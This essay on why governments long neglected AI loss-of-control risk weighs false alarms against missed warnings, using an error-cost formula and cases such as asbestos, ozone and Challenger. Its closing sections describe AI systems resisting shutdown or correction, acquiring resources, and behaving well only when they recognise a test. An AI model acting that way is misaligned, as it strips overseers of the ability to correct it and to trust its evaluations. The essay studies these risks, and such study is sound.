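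Governments kept working on the risk, however. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 presented AI as a race that America had to win, but it also told officials to evaluate leading models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. By December 2026, with the Californian and European laws in force, governments were no longer ignoring the risk, and the debate had moved to what companies should have to prove.

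### A presumption for innovation

One explanation for the long neglect is that AI policy followed the American approach to the internet. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from most liability for what their users post. The next year, in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the Clinton administration told officials to let the private sector lead and to avoid undue restrictions.

Supporters of this approach call it "permissionless innovation". Adam Thierer, a policy researcher, defended it in a 2014 book of that name. He argued that people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society, and that problems can be dealt with once they appear. This rule explicitly puts the burden of proof on critics and sets a high standard for meeting it.

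Some of AI's keenest supporters go further than Thierer. Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that more technology can solve any material problem. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) interprets the manifesto as treating entrepreneurs as the main source of progress and regulators as an impediment to it. One manifesto cannot show how many people share this view, but Andreessen is a prominent technology investor, and the Trump administration's policies in 2025 were consistent with it.

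A presumption for innovation explains why the United States did not restrict AI, but it does much less to explain why governments paid so little attention to the risk, since they can fund research on loss of control without restricting any company. The explanation also fits the European Union poorly. The EU has been far readier than the United States to regulate technology, yet the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added the duties on systemic risk only later. Something besides American attitudes to the internet must have led governments to neglect the subject.

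### Scientific caution

Hansson observed that scientists put the burden of proof on whoever asserts a new phenomenon. This would explain why many of them were reluctant to endorse warnings about machines that did not exist. Even some people who are alarmed about AI partly accept this reasoning. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) calls dismissing the dangers of existing systems "denialism", but considers "skepticism" a fair word for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that has not been built.

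But scientific caution doesn't justify what the 2009 panel recommended. If researchers lack evidence that an intelligence explosion will happen, the cautious conclusion is that they don't know whether it will. Telling the public that it is unlikely requires separate evidence. Horvitz and Selman's interim report mentions a "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but doesn't explain it or give a probability. The panel held predictions of catastrophe to a stricter standard of proof than its own reassurance.

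### Failed predictions and science fiction

AI researchers had good reason to distrust bold forecasts, because so many from their own field had been wrong. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. The British government cut most of its funding for AI research after a scathing review in 1973. The White House's 2016 report mentioned the field's "long history of excessive optimism" and illustrated it with early forecasts of machine translation. The 2009 panel's chairs noted that AI scientists openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

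Science fiction made the subject look even less serious. Horvitz and Selman linked public fear of AI to novels and films about robots that escape control. In May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two Oxford professors who study technology and society, were still warning against "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science".

This explanation fits the timing better than the others, at least until 2023. The main arguments about loss of control had been in print since the 1960s, but Selman's colleagues changed their minds when machine perception improved, and governments followed after ChatGPT. The forecasts became harder to dismiss once the technology began to work. The explanation fails for 2025, when models were improving quickly but governments were talking less about safety.

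The record of failed predictions was always a weak reason for doing nothing. It suggests that advanced AI will arrive later than enthusiasts expect, but it offers little evidence about whether people will be able to control it. Yampolskiy adds that safety methods might take even longer to develop than the AI itself, in which case a long wait is a reason to start early. Forecasters can also underestimate the pace of progress. Ten years after the White House council put human-level AI at least decades away, an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

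The council reported that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. Computer scientist Bill Hibbard guessed in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) that officials knew this was an understatement and chose it to avoid alarming the public. He offered no direct evidence, and the council's stated reliance on expert opinion is enough to explain the comparison.

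### Voters and future people

Governments may have ignored the risks of advanced AI less because they seemed distant than because nobody could estimate them credibly. If advanced AI is decades away, politicians who face elections every few years will get little credit for spending money on its risks now, partly because people who have not been born cannot vote. But governments do sometimes prepare for remote disasters. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids 140 metres or more across, though nobody expected a large one to hit soon. Astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often they strike, but nobody can do the same for a loss of control over AI.

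Voters may also care less about the far future than philosophers do. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

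Anyone who mainly counts deaths should say that the step from nobody dying to 80% of people dying is greater than the step from 80% to 100%. Anyone who mainly cares about humanity's future should say the second step is greater, because it leaves no survivors to rebuild. Parfit held the second view but expected most people to disagree.

To find out why people answer as they do, the researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. One version replaced people with zebras and another replaced death with sterility, both to make the immediate suffering less vivid. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a "utopia" version described a very long and happy future if humanity survived. The table gives the share of participants who found extinction "uniquely bad", the researchers' term for thinking the step from 80% to 100% was greater.

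| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American one 855 and the student one 196. The last group had only 71, whom the researchers recruited partly through a newsletter for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Among the public and students, all differences from the basic question were statistically significant except the effect of the sterility version in the American sample.

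Most people, then, do not think of humanity's lost future unless someone brings it up. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain why society spends so little on existential risk, but they caution that the answers may not be people's considered views. The result can explain only part of this neglect, because people do not have to value future generations to worry about AI that could kill billions of people now alive. A catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity would be the worst event in history, and participants who judged catastrophes by the number of deaths had every reason to want to prevent it.

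Support for prevention is wide but not very strong. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that 78% thought human extinction would be bad. On average, participants also rated preventing it as more important to fund than other areas of government, such as education and health care. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) instead asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues. Participants put preventing extinction behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

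Coleman and colleagues also asked 185 Americans how likely extinction was this century, and how likely it would have to be to become society's highest priority. The median answers were 5% and 30%. In an experiment with 1,000 people, they first asked half the participants the same question about a risk to a city of one million. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but people's priorities hardly changed. Training another group to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size did not change priorities either.

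These surveys covered extinction from any cause, so they can't show what voters think about AI in particular, but they suggest that a politician who proposed spending more on prevention would have met little hostility. The median participant thought that 11% of the world's income should go to reducing extinction risk and that only 2% did. But politicians lacked a group of voters who would punish them for doing nothing.

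### Commercial interest in doubt

Companies that sell AI and researchers whose careers depend on it have a reason to play down its risks. Yampolskiy compares them to tobacco companies that told the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He also reports that senior researchers feared that work on deliberately malevolent AI could hurt the field's funding, and contacted people who had written about it.

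Many AI companies have publicly warned about their own technology. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Some critics think these warnings serve commercial interests because they make the products sound powerful. But a commercial motive explains very little if both silence about the risks and warnings about them count as evidence for it.

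Commercial interest better explains opposition to specific rules. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm, and argued that the federal government should handle the issue. A company can accept that its technology might be extremely dangerous and still resist a law that makes it prove otherwise. Commercial interest is therefore a plausible reason why acknowledging the risk did not lead to action after 2023. It is a less convincing explanation for the 1960s or 1990s, when no company was close to selling anything like advanced AI.

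### Fixing problems once they appear

The other reasons for inaction seemed safe because people believed they could fix AI's problems as they arose. Yampolskiy's collection of objections includes the claims that we can always turn an AI off, that we can reprogram it if we dislike what it does, and that progress will be gradual enough to leave time to prepare. A commentary printed with Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, added that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness", because more people would get involved over time.

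The commentary was right about the number of people, and experience with software partly supports the broader belief. Companies routinely release faulty programs and fix them later. Even the losses of control that California alleges in its suit against OpenAI were not permanent.

Wiener had already pointed out that this approach works only if operators notice the problem while they can still do something about it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This happens even though the machine works as designed and does not resist anyone.

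### Has the risk received too much attention since 2023?

In June 2023, a month after the extinction statement, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that AI was already doing harm that needed serious discussion and action. They said talk of an all-powerful machine distracted from that harm, like "a magician's sleight of hand", and helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price (2023) quotes the editorial at length in *Big Bang, Low Bar* to criticise it.

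The editors wanted governments to act on AI, and they feared that fascination with a distant catastrophe would let companies escape responsibility. Whether long-term worries distract from present harms is an empirical question. But Price, a philosopher who helped lead a Cambridge centre on existential risk, objects that a journal would need great confidence to set aside a danger this large. The reasons he quotes concern the effects of talking about the risk rather than its likelihood, so someone could accept them all and still think that advanced AI might kill everyone.

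Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems, have since made a fuller case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They say they take long-term risks seriously but think superintelligence receives "outsized attention" while existing models urgently need governance. They note that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. The foundation's fellowship programme also placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

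These facts show that people worried about existential risk have money and access to politicians, but not how much attention the risk gets compared with other subjects. The $336 million is a lot for a field that barely existed in 2010, but small compared with the approximately $10 billion that Microsoft reportedly agreed in January 2023 to invest in OpenAI.

The senators held nine forums on AI in 2023. One dealt with "doomsday scenarios" and the others with subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and national security. The plan they published in May 2024 called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI innovation outside defence. Most of the rules in Europe's AI Act likewise concern present uses of AI, such as identifying faces, rather than systemic risk.

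## False alarms, missed warnings and the record of both

A government acts on a false alarm when it restricts a technology to prevent a harm that would never have occurred. It misses a warning when it does nothing and the harm occurs. People who think advanced AI gets too much attention fear the first mistake, and people who think it gets too little fear the second. With the same evidence, a government can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common. Research can reduce both, but for a speculative risk the results may come too late.

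### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*. Richard Rudner set out the problem in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

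Scientists could report the probability of harm and let other people decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability must still judge whether the evidence is good enough to accept that figure. He was right that every scientific report involves judgement, but it doesn't follow that scientists must also choose the threshold for action. If a toxicologist reports a 5% to 10% chance of harm, a minister can still decide whether that is too high.

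The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Price quotes, compares emergency rooms with criminal courts. An emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because sending home someone who is having one could be fatal. A criminal court tries hardest to avoid the equivalent of a false alarm, convicting an innocent person, so it lets some guilty people go free.

### The error-cost threshold

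Suppose a needless restriction costs C and an unprevented harm costs L. Count a correct choice as costing nothing, and let p be the probability that the harm will occur without the restriction. Restricting is a mistake only if the harm would not have occurred, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the harm does occur, so its expected cost is p × L. Restriction is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when

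p > C/(C + L).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches the "more likely than not" standard in civil cases. If L is 99 times C, the threshold is 1%. The formula also applies to criminal trials. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

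The formula sets the standard of proof and doesn't determine who bears the burden. But a very low standard has much the same effect as moving the burden. With a threshold of 1%, critics need little evidence to justify a restriction, and a company that wants to avoid one has to show that the chance of harm is below 1%.

L is the extra loss from failing to act. If a restriction costs the same whether or not it turns out to be needed, L equals the harm minus that cost, and the threshold is the cost of the restriction divided by the harm. A 1% threshold then means that the harm is 100 times the cost of the restriction.

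Medical researchers worked out the same rule for treatment decisions in the 1970s, but it never became widespread, partly because doctors had to put a number on every downside. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, instead start with the probability and ask how much worse missing the disease would have to be than treating a healthy person to justify treatment. In their example, a woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics would be worthwhile only if failing to treat her were about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They doubt that it is that much worse, so they would wait.

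The formula requires measuring both harms on the same scale, which is hard when one is a delay in new medicines and the other is human extinction. It also applies only if the restriction would eliminate the risk. If it would remove only a quarter of the risk, perhaps because developers abroad would carry on, a 1% threshold rises to 4%.

Precaution can also create dangers of its own. The economist Talbot Page argued in 1978 that for many environmental risks, a reasonable doubt about safety should be enough to justify action, because missed warnings do so much more harm than false alarms. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* points out that this argument holds only if precaution doesn't take significant resources away from other uses or create significant new risks. It adds that most real decisions are about how strict a limit should be, so small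 errors do little harm, although this may not be true for biotechnology or climate change.

For advanced AI, the formula's weakest assumption is that a usable probability exists. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, objects to reducing uncertainty to a single number, because equally authoritative studies can reach very different results from different assumptions. If one credible estimate is 0.1% and another is 10%, a threshold of 1% doesn't settle the decision. The formula still helps people see whether they disagree about the probability, the costs or the restriction.

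### The European Environment Agency's 88 cases

If false alarms were very common, governments would have reason to distrust new warnings. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected only missed warnings. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. In a second volume (2013), Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reviewed 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms.

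Hansen and Tickner found only four genuine false alarms. They counted a case only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more, by their definition) that the risk was not real.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
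| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The swine flu case began when a new virus infected 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials linked it to a rare nerve disease and stopped the program. By then they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, and the committee never properly discussed this. Others thought that distributing the stored vaccine would take too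 long. Storing it would have cost nearly as much but exposed nobody to side effects.

The other three genuine cases were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, a long American delay in approving irradiated food, and extra planting of maize in 1971 against a blight that did much less damage than expected.

Hansen and Tickner took most of their 88 cases from four works, so their count mainly measures how reliable those works' lists of false alarms were. It can't show, as they conclude, that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. To find out how often precaution is needless, researchers would need a sample of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. Mazur, in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, comes closer by taking 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s and looking for early signs that separate the true ones from the false.

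The review also puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a false alarm, since it does not count unsettled cases as false alarms. Among the cases that Hansen and Tickner classified as either real risks or genuine false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. If all 32 unsettled risks proved unreal, and regulators had acted on every one, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 36.

Some of the 28 "real" risks are doubtful too. The classification comes from an earlier study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that this study treats some risks as real without evidence of actual or potential harm, for example by taking deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. The 2013 list includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring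 that food regulators generally consider safe.

The review probably also undercounts the harms of precaution. It excludes the MMR scare because no government restricted the vaccine, though frightened parents refused it. It faults defenders of nuclear power for overlooking radioactive waste and high costs, but doesn't estimate how many deaths from coal smoke more reactors might have prevented. A precaution can also go too far when the risk is real. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, complains in a critique on the Cambridge Network website that British rules make householders treat old ceiling boards with traces of asbestos as hazardous waste.

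The European Environment Agency argues that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and short-term, while the costs of inaction are more diffuse and arrive later. That is true of fitting fans in a factory but less true of banning a technology, because nobody can identify the patients whom an uninvented medicine would have saved.

### Asbestos and ozone

Asbestos is one of the clearest missed warnings. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* traces the first warning to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust had injured workers' lungs. The next year a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a sick asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry in 1906 that factories were now controlling the dust, so the disease was less likely. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry left asbestos off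 its list of causes of industrial disease.

In 1906 officials had a handful of reports of harm from asbestos and a plausible mechanism. They could not have known that it causes cancer, because doctors did not report a link until the 1930s. The evidence they had justified better ventilation and a count of the dead, but hardly a ban on a useful fireproof material. Because ventilation and counting were cheap, even a low probability of harm was enough to justify them.

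The British government commissioned its first health study of asbestos workers only in 1928. It found lung disease in a quarter of the 363 workers examined, and in 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. According to Gee and Greenberg, the harm was also harder to prove because asbestos cancers take decades to appear. Each new set of deaths reflected older, dustier conditions, so factories could say they had since solved the problem. Around 2000, they estimated that asbestos would kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the European Union over the next 35 years.

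Governments acted much faster to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer. They had a theory and laboratory chemistry, but nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, according to the chronology in *Ozone and CFC's*. Manufacturers had other propellants, so the ban would have cost little even if the warning had been wrong.

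Countries were slower to give up the other uses. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to research but didn't require any cuts. Two months later, the British scientist Joe Farman and two colleagues reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that the models had not predicted. Governments agreed on binding cuts only after this discovery, in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, 13 years after the 1974 warning. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, from the environmental policy institute IGSD, nonetheless calls this an immediate global response to the warning.

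Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited "good fortune rather than good judgement". Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, also described the world as lucky in his 1995 lecture. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. Crutzen thought that if industry had chosen bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

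### Recombinant DNA and nanomachines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing together DNA from different species. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, including any that might give bacteria new toxins or the genes of tumour viruses. They admitted that the dangers were potential rather than demonstrated.

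In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded. Researchers then found that the usual laboratory bacterium colonised people poorly, and that tumour-virus DNA was much less infectious inside bacteria than in the virus itself. The institutes began relaxing the rules substantially in 1979 and had dropped most of them by the early 1980s.

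The original fears now look largely like a false alarm, and James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. But the pause lasted only seven months and covered a narrow set of experiments, though some cancer researchers waited years longer. The scientists could also gather evidence safely by starting with weakened organisms in secure laboratories. The review's list of 88 alleged false alarms omits this episode, another reason to doubt that the list is complete.

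The fear of self-replicating nanomachines, which Hansson used as an example of great uncertainty, produced even less regulation. The engineer Eric Drexler warned in 1986 that machines the size of bacteria might copy themselves and spread too fast to stop. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy urged people to give up such research. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's machines were physically impossible. In 2003 the US Congress ordered a study of the responsible development of nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines, but did not restrict them.

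Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported in 2004 that they had seen no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They thought regulators should worry more about tiny manufactured particles that people could inhale. Drexler argued the same year that there was little reason to make free-roaming replicators, because factories could build things molecule by molecule without them.

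Governments were right to study the risk from this kind of self-replicating nanomachine without restricting the field, since nobody was close to building one and there would probably have been time to reconsider. Because nobody has built one, we don't know how dangerous it would be, and we can't call the warning false in the way the saccharin warning was. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to build the systems that critics fear.

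### The Challenger launch

The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, recommended a delay. They feared that freezing weather would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the joints in the boosters. Price recounts that a NASA official said he was "appalled", and that Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The seals failed, and all seven crew members died.

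Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, whereas normally they had to show that it was safe. They couldn't prove it was unsafe, because no shuttle had ever launched in such cold and seals had been damaged on both warm and cool days.

The commission later found a clearer pattern by including the flights with undamaged seals. All four launches at about 17°C or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. So useful evidence already existed, but the engineers had only an evening to make their case, and launching had become the default.

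Managers and engineers also disagreed about how dangerous the shuttle was in general. NASA's managers put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, put it at about 1 in 100. The 24 earlier flights had all returned safely, but there was a 79% chance of that even if the engineers were right. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

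Suppose that losing the crew and shuttle was 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay. Waiting would then have been the better choice if the cold added more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Someone who put that added chance at 1 in 100 should have waited, while someone who put it at 1 in 100,000 should have launched.

### Harms with no second chance

Past cases are a better guide to how institutions treat warnings than to how likely an unprecedented disaster is. The asbestos inquiry treated a lack of evidence as reassurance, and NASA's managers resisted a warning that would have delayed them. An AI company under pressure to release a model could easily make either mistake. In both past cases, people could also have gathered evidence cheaply but did not do so in time.

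We can't estimate the chance of human extinction by counting how many past warnings of it came true, because nobody would be alive to record one that had. A long list of failed doomsday predictions may be a good reason to distrust the people who made them, but the list would contain no successes no matter how great the danger was.

A clean safety record is also weak evidence about rare harms. Kaur (2026) shows this for AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a model responds harmfully to either one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. If it passes all 520 prompts in a test, the odds that it has the higher failure rate fall by only 23%. If both rates were ten times as high, 458 clean responses would cut those odds by 90%. Kaur concludes that existing tests are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. More discriminating tests could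 help, but not if the model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

People have occasionally had to rule out a world-ending disaster before they could safely run an experiment. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had been, before the first atomic explosion in 1945, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed the project leader Arthur Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. By the error-cost formula, that limit implies that destroying the Earth was about 330,000 times as bad as needlessly giving up the bomb. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, denied that there had ever been a real chance of igniting the atmosphere.

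The physicists could rule out that disaster by calculation because they understood the relevant reactions well enough to leave a wide margin for error. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a highly capable AI system will behave, so developers have to rely on tests of weaker systems and on arguments that the results will carry over to stronger ones.

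## When a mere possibility counts as a reason

When nobody can calculate the chance of a harm, people often argue from the mere possibility of it. That is sometimes a good reason to act. But if it were always enough, anyone could block a technology by imagining a disaster it might cause, or win funding for it by imagining a great benefit. In the 2000s, philosophers argued about when a possibility is reason enough to act, mostly in debates over nanotechnology and plans to enhance the human body.

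### Nordmann's case against speculative ethics

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann accused ethicists of spending their effort on technologies that nobody knew how to build, such as treatments for immortality and machines that read minds. His argument in *If and Then* (2007) goes roughly like this:

1. Someone points out that if a technology became possible, it would raise an ethical problem.
2. The "if" then drops out, and people discuss the problem as though they already had it.
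3. Ethical concern is scarce, so attention to an imagined problem leaves less for real ones.
4. Imagined futures therefore crowd out the present, and ethicists should start from the technologies and research programmes that exist now.

Nordmann's clearest example of the missing "if" concerns ageing. If doctors could stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. That is true, but it easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts such research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

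Extrapolating from past progress can also hide the "if" in a forecast. In 2002, paralysed patients with brain implants could send a computer 2 bits a minute, and four years later they could send 40. The draft minutes of one workshop included a projection that such patients might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that spelling out words through concentration was not a step towards transmitting thoughts. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too optimistic but not absurd. Nordmann was right about transmitting thoughts, since these implants decode a person's attempts to speak.

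Nordmann also complained that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had reversed the burden of proof. People who want action on global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real. Bostrom and Ord had suggested that much opposition to enhancing human intelligence came from an irrational preference for the status quo. Nordmann took this to mean that anyone who declined to prepare for an unknowable future first had to show that they weren't biased. He found a similar fault in Bostrom's 2006 advice to consider the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years because nobody could safely assume it wouldn't arrive.

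Bostrom asked people only to consider the possibility, and that advice still looks sound. But Nordmann was right that failing to rule something out doesn't make it probable.

Nordmann did accept reasonable extrapolations, which he thought we could recognise by checking whether people already use the imagined future to justify research they are funding. Advanced AI now passes that check easily. OpenAI's charter says the company will try to build AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and investors have given it billions of dollars to do so. Nordmann's 2007 critique of speculation about mind-reading machines therefore has little force against discussing loss of control over AI today.

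### Roache and Grunwald

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that speculation was a red herring. If ethicists refused to discuss scenarios they found too speculative, scientists would work without ethical guidance, and ethicists would have to abandon some of their most important projects. She thought people should concentrate on whatever would do the most good, whether or not the issue was current. She also noted that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can recommend preparing for a very unlikely outcome if the harm would be severe enough.

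This is a good answer to the claim that ethical concern is scarce. If it is scarce, we should allocate it carefully, which means considering how bad a problem could be as well as how soon it might arrive. But Roache's approach needs at least a rough probability, and it might let a large enough imagined harm outweigh everything else, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

Grunwald, a German philosopher who studies technology assessment, takes a middle position. He thinks speculation about future technologies is legitimate if people first establish what anyone knows about the future they are imagining. He calls the result "explorative philosophy" rather than applied ethics, and thinks it helps people understand their concepts and themselves. On this view, a speculative scenario might justify more research but could hardly justify a ban.

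Grunwald's distinction is useful, but a subject can move quickly from one side of it to the other. Loss of control over AI was mostly a topic for philosophers in 2010, but by 2025 it was a category of reportable incident in Californian law.

### Hansson's mere possibility arguments

Hansson offers a way to sort good arguments of this kind from bad ones. He calls an argument a *mere possibility argument* if it draws a conclusion from the bare fact that an action could have a certain result. In Hansson's account it has a negative and a positive form:

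- **Negative:** A can lead to B. B should not happen. So we should not do A.
- **Positive:** A can lead to B. B should happen. So we should do A.

The mere possibility of harm can be a decisive reason against an action. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to believe that it is, but he should still put it down.

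Suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the right organ, because they could have toxic effects that appear only after years of use. Hansson finds this argument much less persuasive than the warning to the factory visitor. The visitor loses nothing by heeding the warning, but stopping the research could deprive patients of devices that cure diseases better than existing treatments.

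Hansson points out that people can invent an unlimited number of arguments from mere possibility. For example, almost anything we do could cause a social conflict that ends in war. He warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody happens to have mentioned, or noticing only those that support what we already believe. He proposes two tests to guard against both mistakes.

The *test of alternative effects* is to look for an opposite result of the same technology that is at least as plausible and important as the one cited in the argument. Brain implants could let someone control another person's behaviour, but they could also let disabled people regain control of their bodies. If the two results matter equally, the argument against implants fails, but that doesn't show that we should develop them.

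The *test of alternative causes* checks whether the result is just as plausible without the technology. Some critics feared a "nano divide" between people with and without access to nanotechnology. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could create such a divide, so this is no special reason to avoid nanotechnology. He similarly rejects the popular argument for nanotechnology that it could provide cheap desalination, because biotechnology or something else could too, and nobody had outlined a credible way for nanotechnology to do it.

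### Could advanced AI escape human control?

Hansson's tests apply to whole arguments, so the result depends on the proposed action as well as the feared outcome. One such argument is that advanced AI could permanently escape human control, so nobody should ever build it.

This argument does poorly on the test of alternative effects, because advanced AI could also save humanity, for instance by helping to stop a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone. If we know only that both outcomes are possible, neither possibility settles the matter. The argument is much stronger if it concludes only that developers should check whether they can control a model before releasing it. Checking barely reduces the chance that AI will save us, so that chance gives developers little reason to skip it.

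The argument does well on the test of alternative causes, at least when applied to all developers. Other things could ruin humanity's future, but machines cannot take control unless someone builds machines capable of it. The argument is weaker when applied to a single developer. If one company stopped and its rivals carried on, a loss of control might be almost as plausible as before. The order the nonprofits want in San Francisco has a similar problem, because it would bind five American companies and no Chinese ones.

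To be more than a mere possibility, a claim needs a mechanism and evidence that the mechanism operates. For AI existential risk, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual mechanism. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so an AI system may pursue a goal that differs from theirs. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running and acquires resources, so it may resist attempts to switch it off or correct it. If it is also far more capable than the people trying to stop it, it may succeed.

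Some evidence already supports the early steps, including the temporary losses of control that OpenAI reported to California's attorney general. The evidence would be much stronger if models resisted correction more often as they became more capable, despite training against it. If they reliably accepted correction in situations they took to be real, that would count against the claim.

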